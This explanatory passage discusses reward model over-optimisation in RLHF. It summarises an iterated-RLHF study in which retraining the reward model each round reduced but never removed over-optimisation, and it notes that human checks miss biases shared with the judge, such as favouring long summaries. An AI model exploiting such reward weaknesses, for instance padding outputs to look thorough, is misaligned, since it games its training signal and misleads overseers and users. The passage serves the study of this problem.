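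One check is unlikely to be enough, because the search can move on to a different weakness. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new preferences on the language model's latest outputs in each of four rounds and retrained the reward model each time. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, and training on the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. A small amount remained after the fourth round in every design they tested. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters, so the experiments didn't include the effects of real raters getting tired or changing their minds.

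Human checks also fail when people share the judge's bias. Bakshi and Bose note that their calibration can't detect an error shared by the learned score and the person who supplies the ranking. Raters who skim may, like the judge, favour long summaries because they look thorough, and collecting more of their ratings would seem to confirm the mistake. A task-based score, such as a test of what readers remember from each summary, would be less susceptible to this bias.
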